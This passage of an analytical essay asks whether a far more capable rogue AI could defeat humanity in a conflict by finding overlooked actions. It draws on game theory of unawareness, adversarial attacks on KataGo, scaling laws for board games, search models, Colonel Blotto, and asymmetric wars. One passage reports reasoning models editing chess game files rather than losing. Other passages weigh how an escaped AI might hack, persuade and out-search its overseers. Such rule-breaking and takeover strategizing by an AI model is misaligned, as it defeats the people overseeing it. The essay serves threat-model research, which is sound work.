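The novice can try at least seven of the twelve. Several of these, such as the gun and the bribe, require means or ruthlessness but no understanding of chess. If both players have a gun, the difference in their ratings stops mattering, as the arming claim would predict. Skill still helps with some of the others. A grandmaster could probably move a piece without a novice noticing, but a novice would find it much harder to do the same to a grandmaster.

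Counting items like this is not a fair test of the widening claim, however. A human wrote the list, so it contains only methods that a human could think of, and Yudkowsky argues that the most dangerous ones would be missing. The list does show that many actions outside the rules are obvious to everyone. Chess players know they could shoot their opponents, but they rarely do because of the consequences. Prison does not deter an AI, so the two sides may also differ in which obvious actions they are willing to take.

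### Each side plays the game it sees

Standard game theory assumes that every player is aware of every possible move. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, dropped this assumption by replacing the single game with a collection of games. One is the real game, as an all-knowing observer would describe it. The others are games that the players think they are in, or that they believe other players think they are in. At each turn, the theory specifies which game the player about to move believes is the real one.

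In the main example, player A can stop, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to player B. B then has two moves. One gives A 2 and B 3, and the other gives A 0 and B 2. If A sees the whole game, A passes, because B will prefer 3 to 2. But if A has never thought of B's better move, A expects to get 0 from passing, so A stops and both players get 1. If A knows about the move but thinks B may have overlooked it, A should pass only if the chance that B has overlooked it is below one half.

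Here A's ignorance also hurts B, so B would gain by telling A about the move beforehand. A secret option is most useful when the two sides' interests are opposed, but when both want to avoid a fight, secrecy can prevent an agreement that the option would have made possible.

A strategy is normally a plan for every situation that could arise, but players can't plan for discovering an option they are unaware of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate plan for each game the player might come to believe is being played. In a "generalized Nash equilibrium", each plan is a best response within the game it belongs to. They prove that every game with unawareness has such an equilibrium, essentially by treating the same person before and after a discovery as two different players.

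An overlooked action can't be modeled by deleting it from the game or by having the player give it zero probability, as Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2009) show in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*. Suppose two friends are choosing between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. The second friend would love to go to a Mozart concert out of town, but only the first has a car. If the first friend refuses to lend it, the second can infer that the first expects to enjoy another concert more than the Mozart, which can only be the Bach, and so goes to the Bach too. But if the second friend has never heard of the Mozart concert, they can infer nothing from the first friend's silence about it. In the same way, an opponent who holds back a weapon reveals something about its plans only if the other side knows the weapon exists.

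Their other example is about warnings. A decision maker must choose between two policies, one for normal conditions and one for, say, an emergency. An expert who can see the conditions wants the right policy chosen and would lose a lot by lying. The expert recommends the emergency policy. A decision maker who knew about the emergency but thought it had no chance of happening would take the advice, because only an emergency could explain it. A decision maker who had never conceived of the emergency would conclude that the expert was being irrational and carry on as normal, or might make up a wrong explanation, such as that the expert's interests were opposed to theirs. An early warning about a rogue AI could fail in the same way if it described something officials had never imagined.

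### A town that has never heard of a ram

In the gate game, a defender that knows about the ram but has no patrol guards the north gate two nights in three and loses 1/3 on average. A defender that has never heard of the ram thinks it is still playing the original game, so it tosses a coin each night to choose which gate to guard. The challenger brings the ram to the north gate every time, winning 1 if the guard is at the south gate and 0 otherwise, so the defender loses 1/2 on average instead of 1/3.

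The patrol makes the difference larger. Suppose again that each patrol adds 0.3 to the defender's losses. A defender who knows about the ram sends out the patrol a third of the time and loses only 0.1. A defender who doesn't know about the ram sees only the added loss, so it never sends out the patrol and goes on losing 0.5, five times as much as it needs to. It has a perfect countermeasure, can deploy it in time and can bear the added loss, and fails to use it only because it doesn't know about the ram.

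Surprise can equally favor the defender. If the challenger knows about the ram but not the patrol, it uses the ram two times in three and expects to gain 1/3. A defender who sends out the patrol every night then holds the challenger to an average of about −0.37. Overlooking an option hurts whichever side does it, so the widening claim needs the further assumption that the less skilled side usually overlooks more.

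A surprise also tends to work only once. After the first night, everyone in town knows what a ram is, and the challenger's average falls back to 0.1. But that doesn't help the defenders if the first breach ends the siege.

Defenders can do better if they know that there might be actions they haven't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo model this awareness with a "virtual move", an unknown action that a player adds to its picture of the game along with a guess about how things would stand afterwards. They compare this to chess programs, which look a certain number of moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. Suppose the defender guesses that some unknown attack can beat a guard at either gate, but that the patrol would catch it as reliably as it catches the ram. The defender's best plan in this imagined game is to send out the patrol half the time and guard each gate a quarter of the time.

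Against the real ram, that plan holds the challenger to an average of 0.15. The defender still doesn't know what a ram is and has overestimated what one can do, but it avoids seven-eighths of the loss its ignorance would otherwise have caused. However, it also loses 0.15 a night if no secret weapon exists. The plan also depends on the patrol being the right response. If the challenger were digging a tunnel far below the patrol, the patrol would be useless. Halpern and Rêgo mention other responses to such a suspicion, including putting off a decision and trying to make peace.

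### When the weaker player finds the trick

The less skilled side sometimes finds the surprising options, so people can't ignore the possibility of surprising a superior opponent. Two cases from board games show this.

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that studies dangerous AI behavior, had language models play chess against Stockfish. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often altered the game's files rather than lose. Models that do not reason at length before answering, such as GPT-4o, tried such tactics only after a hint that normal play would fail.

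Language models are far worse at chess than the engine Stockfish. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 games against Stockfish at a reduced strength of 2200 Elo, with a list of candidate moves to choose from. The games ended in roughly even positions on average. Against Stockfish at 1320 Elo, five other models did little or no better than random play.

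So the weaker chess player found a winning action that the stronger one could not counter. Stockfish takes in positions and outputs moves, and cannot detect that someone has changed a file. But the language models were weaker only at chess. They are far more capable with computers than Stockfish is, and the models that reason at length found the trick without a hint. General ability, rather than skill at chess, decided the wider contest. This gives some support to the widening claim, provided that "skill" means skill at the contest actually taking place.

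The hint was only that the usual approach would fail, but it was enough to make the models look for another one. A side that lacks ideas can sometimes find them with very little outside help.

Go is a better test because the weak player stays within the rules. Players place stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their best program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes a good home computer over an hour.

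The winning program is terrible at Go. *Human games*, on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The program beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detects the problem only one move before it loses the whole group. No single rating can describe these results, because the program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the program. Arbital had already noted that an agent can be less competent than people overall and still surprise them by searching where they don't.

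Finding the weakness took a great deal of work. Wang and colleagues used about 14% as much computing power on the attack as KataGo's whole training had taken. They could also query KataGo's network on any position and practice against a copy that never changed. KataGo had been in wide use since 2019 and, as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

Using the weakness is much easier than finding it. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the program's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would practically never lose to anyone.

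KataGo's loss to a much weaker player with a simple plan supports the arming claim, because an overwhelming lead in skill did not protect it. The loss also supports the widening claim, because finding that plan took a powerful search, and a superintelligent AI would presumably be very good at searching. Much depends on which side can practice against the other. Developers may still have a copy of an escaped AI to test, though the escaped AI may have changed since. An AI cannot play millions of games against a fixed copy of humanity, but it has an enormous record of how people behave.

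### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. By May 2023 the original attacking program had almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the improved KataGo playing at a superhuman setting.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own training on such positions, which had continued into 2024. A new attacker still beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker used a completely different trick to beat an earlier version in 91% of games when KataGo examined fewer positions per move.

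For the second defense, they alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The resulting version beat every earlier attacker, but a new one trained with less than 5% as much computing power won 81% of its games. *Iterated adversarial training* reports that this attacker wins only 4% of the time when KataGo looks further ahead, examining eight times as many positions. For the third defense, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, but ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program only faces an opponent that chooses moves exactly as it does.

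Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report more success with a network that combines both types, which cut the attack's success rate from about 70% to 24%. However, they measured this on 24 games from the original attacker, and the earlier defenses had also done well until someone trained a new attacker. KataGo's update log lists stronger networks in March and April 2026, but no tests of them against these attacks. Greater strength alone is little reassurance, since KataGo was already superhuman when the attacks worked best.

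People see the ring variants as nearly the same and find them about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo seems to learn each one separately. A defender who prepares only for the attacks it has already seen, however many there are, is likewise vulnerable to new variants.

### Guarding against actions that nobody has imagined

Defenders can block a whole class of tricks without imagining each one if they can take away something that all of them need. This worked once in the Go experiments. Before the ring attack, Wang and colleagues had trained a program that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers responded with a rule that KataGo may pass only when passing can no longer change the result.

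The rule blocks every trick that relies on an early pass, including those that nobody has invented yet. The attacking program lost all 1,000 of its games against the repaired KataGo. The repaired version still played almost as well as the old one, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it. In the chess case, the equivalent would be to deny the language model permission to change the files, so nobody would have to guess what it might write in them.

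The same idea applies outside games when people know what an action requires. For example, someone who has only ordinary chemicals can't make gold from lead, so a guard doesn't need to know which recipe they plan to try.

But banning one class of actions doesn't stop attacks that use others. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack by training a new attacker after they banned early passes. KataGo could stop passing early with almost no loss of strength, but the ring attack works through ordinary stone placement, which can't be banned. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes the same pattern, in which each defense answers a particular attack and an attacker needs only one undefended route.

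Restricting an AI enough to make it safe would often remove its most useful abilities. A system that could only answer whether a theorem is provable might be safe, but it couldn't help run a hospital. A system that writes anything longer for people to read can try to persuade them, which makes human psychology part of its domain. *Almost all real-world domains are rich* says a central difficulty is restricting an AI this tightly while also knowing that the restriction has worked. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a restriction is closer to 20% or 80%.

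People can also be wrong about which options they have taken away. An evolutionary program that was supposed to produce a clock circuit once made a radio out of its transistors, so a circuit board without a radio is not necessarily safe. Not every physical connection is a way out, though. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, but it is hard to see how any agent could use that.

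Restrictions of this kind also have to be in place before an AI escapes. Until then, its developers can refuse it a network connection or a bank account without knowing what it would do with them. After an escape, they would have to find every copy, account and human helper it had acquired, and they could miss some.

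## Whether larger games widen the gap between strong and weak players

If more possible moves increase the advantage of skill, strong players should beat weak ones more reliably on a large board than on a small one. The experiments partly support this, but the effect has limits in both directions.

### Counting levels of skill

The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014) describes backgammon author Bill Robertie's measure of how much room a game leaves for skill. It uses a chain of players from the best in the world down to an absolute beginner, in which each player beats the next 75% of the time. The number of steps in the chain is the game's "complexity number". Robertie's rough figures are 40 for Go, 14 for chess, 10 for Scrabble, and 8 each for checkers, backgammon and no-limit hold'em poker.

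Robertie's figures of 40 for Go and 14 for chess probably aren't comparable, so they don't show that the game with more possible moves (361 for Go's first player, against 20 for White in chess) has the wider gap between strong and weak players. Robertie's 14 for chess comes from a chain of players in which each beats the next 75% of the time, a gap of about 190 Elo points. Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues (2015), in *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model*, use 60% steps, which are only about 70 points each. They cite an estimate from European Go ratings that gives 13 classes of player with 75% steps, or about 35 with 60% steps, and they take it as support for Robertie's 40. With steps of equal size, the two games are about level, since Go has 13 classes and chess 14 with 75% steps, or about 35 and 38 with 60% steps.

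The count also depends on what people treat as a single contest. A game of backgammon lasts a few minutes and the dice can easily decide it, so Robertie treats a match to 25 points as one contest, which takes about as long as a tournament game of chess. A longer match would even out more of the luck and raise the count without giving players any new moves. Cauwet and colleagues point out that a contest over who was born first would be extremely deep by this measure, even though it involves no skill.

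### The same players on a bigger board

A fairer test keeps the game and the players fixed and changes only the board. Cauwet and colleagues did this with programs that choose a move by simulating many continuations. One of their games was NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal and the first player without a legal move loses. Their seven programs made between 125 and 8,000 simulations per move. The strongest was 186 Elo points above the weakest on a 5×5 board and 263 points above it on a 6×6 board, so its expected score against the weakest rose from about 74% to 82%. On a 7×7 board, only an eightfold difference in simulations was enough to produce a 305-point gap. Doubling the board in Chinese Dark Chess, where the pieces start face down, widened the gap from 271 to 324 points.

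These results support the claim that larger games widen the gap between strong and weak players, but they don't show why. A larger board might make each improvement in play worth more. Or it might just take longer to master, so strong players can keep improving after they would have run out of things to learn on a small board.

### Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) ran the experiment that best separates these explanations. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules work on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game larger without changing anything else.

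Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing itself. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers with 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another, with 1,024 games per pair and about 700 million in all. Jones set the ratings relative to an existing program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so a rating of 0 means perfect play on every board.

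Training compute serves as a proxy for skill here. On each board, the best ratings stay at the level of random play at first, then rise by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, and level off at perfect play. On the rising part, a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Jones fitted a single slope to all the boards at once, so it is partly an assumption that the slope is the same on each. The assumption was a good one, since lines fitted to the small boards predicted the results on the larger boards well.

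Board size changes where the slope starts and ends. Each step up in size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needs more than 100,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. The distance from random to perfect play also grows, from about 240 points on 3×3 to nearly 1,900 on 9×9. (The paper's text gives the growth as 500 points per step, but the fitted line gives 270, which agrees with the total of about 2,000 that Jones reports for the 9×9 board.) In Hex, then, a larger board allows more steps of skill between random and perfect play, but each step gives no greater advantage than on a smaller board.

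We can also use the fitted lines to compare a program given 10¹² operations of training compute with an opponent given a hundred times as many.

| Board | Weaker program's rating | Stronger program's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 0 (perfect) | 0 (perfect) | 0 |
| 5×5 | −430 | 0 (perfect) | 430 |
| 6×6 | −860 | 0 (perfect) | 860 |
| 7×7 | −1,290 | −270 | 1,020 |
| 8×8 | −1,590 (random) | −700 | 890 |
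| 9×9 | −1,860 (random) | −1,130 | 730 |

On the smallest board both programs play perfectly, so the stronger program's extra compute gives it no advantage. As the board grows, the gap widens, consistent with the claim that larger games favor stronger players, until the weaker program is playing at random and can't get any worse. The gap then narrows because the stronger program keeps getting worse. The stronger program would still win more than 98% of its games on the 9×9 board, so the narrowing has little practical effect at that size, but on much larger boards both programs would be playing at random.

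Adding options helps the stronger side only while that side can still work out how to use them. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) describes a similar idea from game design, the "strategy ladder" of Lantz and colleagues, whose rungs are the strategies players can learn. A game is dull if an easy strategy already wins or if its strategies are too hard for anybody to learn.

### Do other games show the same slope?

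Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero programs on Connect Four, which allows at most 7 possible moves per turn, and Pentago, which allows up to 288. In both games, ten times the compute added about 220 Elo points, up to the level of perfect play, so having more options did not appear to increase the advantage from extra compute. The comparison isn't perfect, because Pentago games are also shorter on average (17 moves against 25). Neumann and Gros also don't know why the same increase in compute adds more than twice as many Elo points in Hex, though they suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks could explain it.

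More recently, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs on Starpilot, a simple shooting game, and on Craftax, a much more open-ended game in which a character fights enemies and explores dungeons. Each program played alone and counted as beating another if it scored more points on the same level. Ten times the compute added 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. At the largest training budget, the Craftax programs were about 2,190 points above random play, compared with 1,310 in Starpilot. Such ratings depend on which programs are in the pool, but the pattern matches the one from Hex. The range of skill was wider in the richer game, but extra compute did not raise ratings any faster.

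More compute doesn't always help, either. In Craftax, a small network briefly overtook a larger one as the training budget grew. Zheng and colleagues think this happened while the programs were switching from fighting to entering dungeons, a more rewarding skill. They doubt that one law covers every environment. Neumann and Gros (2024) report in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* that in checkers and in Oware, an African board game, play improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. Many lines of play in both games lead to the same few endings. The largest networks learned those common late positions better and the more important early positions worse, so the game's structure mattered as well as its size.

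Extra room for skill also matters less once one side is already good enough. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether a lead in computing power lasts depends on what people measure. Leads fade on any measure with an upper limit, such as a win rate, but can last forever on measures without one, such as playing strength. A cheap smartphone now beats the world chess champion, so a far stronger engine has almost nothing left to gain against humans. But they also note that in a contest where the winner takes everything, a tiny lead may matter as much as a huge one. An AI and its human opponents would be in such a contest, as would two rival AIs of nearly equal skill.

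### A simple model of search

The games can't show how good the undiscovered options in the real world are, but a toy model can illustrate what the answer depends on. In the model, two sides are looking for a plan. One examines 1,000 options and the other 1,000,000, and both can tell exactly how good each option is.

If only 1,000 options exist, both sides find the best one and the extra search gains nothing. If there are far more and their quality follows a normal curve, the weaker searcher's best find is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the better searcher's is about 4.9. A thousand times as much search therefore improves the best find by about half. If quality instead has a heavy tail with exponent 2, options twice as good are only four times as rare. The better searcher's best find is then about 32 times as good as the other side's, because 32 is roughly the square root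 of 1,000.

The better searcher nearly always has the better plan in both of the last two cases. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Agents Slow Down* that the best of n independent attempts beats the best of m by 400·log₁₀(n/m) Elo points, whatever the distribution of quality, as long as there are no ties. A thousand times as many attempts gives a lead of 1,200 points, or 999 wins in 1,000. Jones noticed that Hex behaves much like a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. In that game, a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins two games in three.

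So the tail affects only how much better the winning plan is. That margin doesn't matter in a board game with equal material, where any margin wins, but it matters a great deal when the other side has far more resources. A plan 1.5 times as good may not make up for having no army, but one 32 times as good might.

A fight for control may also depend on whether a side finds any plan that works. In that version of the model, the outcome depends entirely on how rare working plans are.

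| Share of options that would work | 1,000 options examined | 1,000,000 options examined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | success almost certain | success almost certain |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% chance | success almost certain |
| 1 in a billion | 1 chance in a million | 1 chance in a thousand |

As in Hex, the advantage of better search rises and then falls as working plans become rarer. Better search is decisive when working plans are rare but not too rare, and nobody knows how rare they are for taking control of the world. Adding options doesn't settle whether better search would be decisive, because if most of the new options are useless, the working ones can become harder to find.

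Real searchers don't examine options at random. Liu and colleagues gave AI agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) for each of 14 open-ended programming and research problems. Several agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts would have, but all of them later fell behind that rate. By contrast, the leading human entrants in programming contests of 10 to 14 days gained more with each doubling of the time. On one contest problem, the ten best humans overtook the agents within days.

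One possible explanation is that an agent settles on an approach early and spends the rest of its effort polishing it. Liu and colleagues show that if quality within each approach followed a normal distribution, an agent with ten times its rival's budget would win only about half the time over a long enough search, because the choice of approach would matter more than the polishing. This weakness is easy to reduce, so it offers only limited comfort. On one problem, splitting the same budget among three separate attempts gained 264 Elo points over one long attempt.

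### Do hidden shortcuts exist?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, thinks a better searcher would find little, because if people haven't found vastly better ways of doing most things, it's usually because there aren't any. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, he supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI is a hundred times smarter than people at everything they do. He argues that people who fear such an AI picture the hero of a television show, who always finds a clever way out because the writers have put one there. He points out that reality contains chaotic systems, problems that no method can solve quickly, and questions that nobody can answer without more data, and says that an AI couldn't cure cancer by thinking alone.

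Hoel also argues the reverse, that as "strategy games get more complex, intelligence often matters less", because small errors grow, predictions get worse, and numbers and position count for more. He compares an AI taking over the world to a game of StarCraft, a real-time war game, in which the AI starts with a single drone and humanity's bases already cover the map.

Some evidence supports Hoel. The gap between strong and weak players narrows on large Hex boards, as one would expect if a game can become too large for its players to master. *Seeding for Success* (2025) found that in all or most of the tabletop games it tested, the random seed, which determines things like the shuffle of the cards, affected the result more as both sides became more skilled. This supports Hoel only indirectly, since his case concerns players of very unequal skill.

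His estimates of how large a head start the weaker side would need are much less well supported. He thinks great human players would consistently beat a superintelligent AI at StarCraft if it had to start 30 seconds late, but he cites no games as evidence. People made the same kind of guess about chess engines playing without a queen, and they turned out to be badly wrong once an engine was trained for that handicap.

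Chess also shows that skill can be decisive without any hidden shortcuts. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* says that AlphaZero rediscovered openings people had played for centuries, and that it mainly taught humans to push their edge pawns a little more often and be less afraid of giving up pawns. Yet the post's author would bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together with a day for each move, won one. So Hoel's premise is roughly true of chess, but his conclusion is false there when both sides have equal material. His conclusion depends mostly on humanity's head start.

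Small differences in reliability can likewise add up to large differences in how often plans succeed. Fogelson and colleagues describe a simple model of long tasks in which every step has to succeed. At 90% reliability per step, a ten-step plan works 35% of the time and a hundred-step plan almost never. At 99%, the figures are 90% and 37%. A side that makes a tenth as many mistakes can attempt plans that are hopeless for its opponent, even if both sides have thought of them. Real plans can often survive a failed step, which would reduce the difference.

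Two of Hoel's limits are weaker than they look. "Problems that no method can solve quickly" refers to P ≠ NP, the unproved conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their answers are to check. But these are exactly the problems where a bigger search helps. It would be more reassuring if good plans were easy to find, because then both sides would have them. On chaos, Hoel asks how an AI could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. One of his readers replies that the AI wouldn't need to predict the weather if its plan worked in any weather, and that simple nudges can steer an unpredictable system.

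The most direct reply to Hoel comes from fields where shortcuts did exist. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had attempted for decades, and found software flaws that knowledgeable people had missed through years of inspection. The ring attack on KataGo was also a shortcut, in a game that people have studied for many centuries. Go may be a better guide than chess here. A commenter on the forecasting post suggests following the trend from tic-tac-toe through chess to Go, and thinks it is evidence against the post's reassuring conclusion.

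Even in mathematics, more search doesn't always produce large gains. Liu and colleagues mention the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Raising the total from 1 to 2 is trivial, but AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better programs, set a record by raising it from 2.634 to 2.635. Near the limit of what geometry allows, the best searcher is barely ahead of the others.

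### How far this carries over to conflict

A large search is also more useful in mathematics and software because ideas can be tested quickly and with few resources. A computer can check a formal proof, or try an attack on a private copy of a program, and a failed attempt does no harm to whoever made it. The theorem doesn't change between attempts. In a conflict, it is often hard to find out whether a general would obey a forged order, or how a government would react to a blackout, without trying it on the real people, and a failed attempt might reveal the whole plan.

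The search model has so far assumed that both sides know exactly how good each option is. Suppose instead that they have to guess, and that their errors are ten times as spread out as the real differences in quality. The option that looks best among a million will then usually be one that the searcher has overrated. If quality and errors are both normally distributed, its true quality will average only about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, against 0.3 for the side that examined a thousand, so nearly all of the advantage of the larger search disappears. Errors of this size wouldn't remove the advantage if quality had a heavy tail, because an option hundreds of times better than average would stand out even to a poor judge.

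A more skilled side would presumably also judge its options better, which could help it more than examining more of them. But some of the knowledge it lacks has to come from experiments. According to the forecasting post, an AI asked to invent a fusion power plant would start from the known ways of confining the fuel, run imperfect simulations, and then plan experiments to improve its designs. It might need far fewer experiments than people do, but it would still have to build the equipment and wait for the results.

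Hoel's limits apply most strongly to the parts of a conflict that depend on new physical technology or on the reactions of large numbers of people. They apply much less to breaking into computers, because an attacker can practice on its own copy of the target's software. They also apply much less to persuading individuals, because an AI that talks to millions of people every day can learn what persuades them without anyone noticing that it is experimenting.

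## When the weaker side in resources gains from new fronts

Hoel compares an AI takeover to a war game in which humanity's bases already cover the map. But the side that owns the map has to guard all of it, while a small opponent can choose where to strike. Each new place to fight spreads the larger force thinner. Extra options can help the side with fewer resources even if it is no more skilled than its opponent. At the start of the main example, that side is the AI.

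### Colonel Blotto

The basic model is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two commanders each divide a fixed force among n battlefields without seeing the other's choice. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it, and both commanders want to win as many as they can. Troops kept in reserve count for nothing. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, point out that a side with n times its opponent's force wins every battlefield, because it can match the opponent's entire army on each one and ties go to the stronger side.

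Brian Roberson solved the less lopsided cases in 2006. Let r be the weaker side's force divided by the stronger side's. With three or more battlefields, the weaker side can expect to win this share of them:

- 0, if r is at most 1/n;
- 2/n − 2/(n²r), if r is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n;
- r/2, if r is between 2/n and 1.

A separate solution covers the narrow gap between the first two cases. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, corrected the exact boundary of the middle case and withdrew the claim that the stronger side has only one optimal pattern of play there, but left the payoffs unchanged.

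Suppose the stronger side has 100 units of force and the weaker side has 10.

| Battlefields | Weaker side's expected share | Expected number won |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.7% | 0.18 |
| 12 | 2.8% | 0.33 |
| 15 | 4.4% | 0.67 |
| 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 40 | 5% | 2 |

With ten battlefields, the stronger side puts 10 units on each and can't lose. With 12, it doesn't have enough units to do that. Its best plan is to put the full 10 units on each battlefield two-thirds of the time, and a random amount between 0 and 10 the rest of the time. The weaker side abandons ten of the 12 battlefields on average and divides its force between the other two. It can't take a battlefield that has the full 10 units, and it wins half of its attacks on the others. It therefore takes each of its two targets one time in six, or a third of a battlefield on average.

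With 20 battlefields, the stronger side sends a random number of troops between 0 and 10 to each, and the weaker side fights for two and wins one, which is 5% of the total. Going from 20 battlefields to 40 doesn't change that share, because both sides send half as many troops to each place. The weaker side then fights for four and wins two.

Kovenock and Roberson call the weaker side's pattern of play "guerrilla warfare". People seem to adopt it without being taught. *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) reports that disadvantaged players in the laboratory left some battlefields empty at random, while advantaged players put varying amounts of resources on all of them.

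New fronts help the weaker side only slightly. A side with a thousandth of its opponent's force wins nothing until there are more than a thousand battlefields, and it never wins more than 0.05% of them. The number it wins keeps rising as battlefields are added, which could matter to an attacker who needs only one opening. But both sides would play differently if a single breach decided the war.

An underdog can gain more from chance than from new fronts. In a version of the game that Friedman solved in 1958, each side's probability of winning a battlefield equals its share of the troops there. A side with 10 units against 100 wins about 9% of the battlefields on average, however many there are. That is nearly twice the largest share it could win by adding battlefields in the original game.

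### Who wants more fronts

*Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a conflict in which the players can add battlefields before they divide their forces. The weaker side adds battlefields if the gap in resources is above a threshold, while the stronger side never adds any.

Roberson's formulas show that with ten battlefields, adding more raises the weaker side's share only if its opponent has more than five times its force. Any resources used to open them would raise that threshold. The stronger side never gains from a new battlefield, since its share is whatever the weaker side doesn't win, and it would rather close some.

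This changes if one side can buy a defense that covers every front at once. Kovenock and Roberson analyze a game in which both sides can buy as many troops as they like, but only one can also buy a shared defense. The side without it can expect to gain nothing overall. The other side's expected gain is exactly what the shared defense saves compared with posting the same troops separately. If 30 units of money buy the equivalent of three troops on each of 20 battlefields, which would otherwise cost 60, the gain is 30. With 40 battlefields and the same price, it is 90. Software can work like this because a program written once can run in millions of places. New fronts could then favor whichever side has the better program, which may be the richer side.

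The stronger side may also have other uses for its forces. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, study a version of the game in which unused forces keep their value. If there are 20 battlefields, each worth 25 units of force to either side, the side with 100 units commits only 50 on average, and its opponent's share of the battlefields doubles from 5% to 10%. Humanity would be in a similar position early on, since most of its people, power stations and computers are needed for other work. A rogue AI could commit nearly everything it had to the conflict.

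Better information can add to what an underdog gains from new fronts. In *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019), the weaker side knows how valuable each battlefield is, while the stronger side knows only how likely each possible value is. With two battlefields, this knowledge never lets the weaker side come out ahead. With a larger even number of battlefields, n, the paper shows that the stronger side can guarantee itself at least a draw if it has more than n/2 times its opponent's force, because it can then send more than the opponent's whole army to each of the n/2 battlefields it expects to be most valuable. It therefore needs more than five times the opponent's force with ten battlefields, and more than ten times with 20.

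A smaller lead might also be enough, since the condition may not be necessary. But the lead known to be safe against a better-informed opponent grows with the number of fronts, which somewhat supports the widening claim.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

The best-known evidence from real conflicts comes from *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), in which the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined 197 asymmetric wars between 1800 and 1998, taken mainly from the Correlates of War data set. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if the stronger side still had at least five times the weaker side's power, or at least ten times before the halving. In Vietnam, the ratio was about 53 to one in favor of the United States,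 even after the halving.

Arreguín-Toft then classified each side's strategy as direct or indirect. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, usually by attacking its armed forces or defending against them. An indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. For the weaker side, this means guerrilla warfare, in which fighters avoid pitched battles and wear the enemy down. For the stronger side, it means what Arreguín-Toft calls barbarism, such as systematic attacks on civilians.

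The stronger side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, whether direct or indirect. When the approaches were opposite, the weaker side won 63%. These wars also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7. Arreguín-Toft thinks this delay defeats the stronger side because its leaders and public expect a quick victory over a much weaker enemy and lose patience when it doesn't come.

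Malcolm Gladwell made the study famous in the *New Yorker*. *How David Beats Goliath*, a LessWrong post, quotes his article as saying that underdogs won 28.5% of all these wars, but 63.6% of those in which they "chose an unconventional strategy". Arreguín-Toft measured whether the two sides used opposite approaches, which is not quite the same as whether the underdog fought unconventionally. In the South African War of 1899 to 1902, the Boers turned to guerrilla warfare, the British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, and the Boers lost. The study counts this as a same-approach war because both sides ended up using indirect strategies. An underdog can also fight conventionally in an opposite-approach war, if the stronger side bombs its cities.

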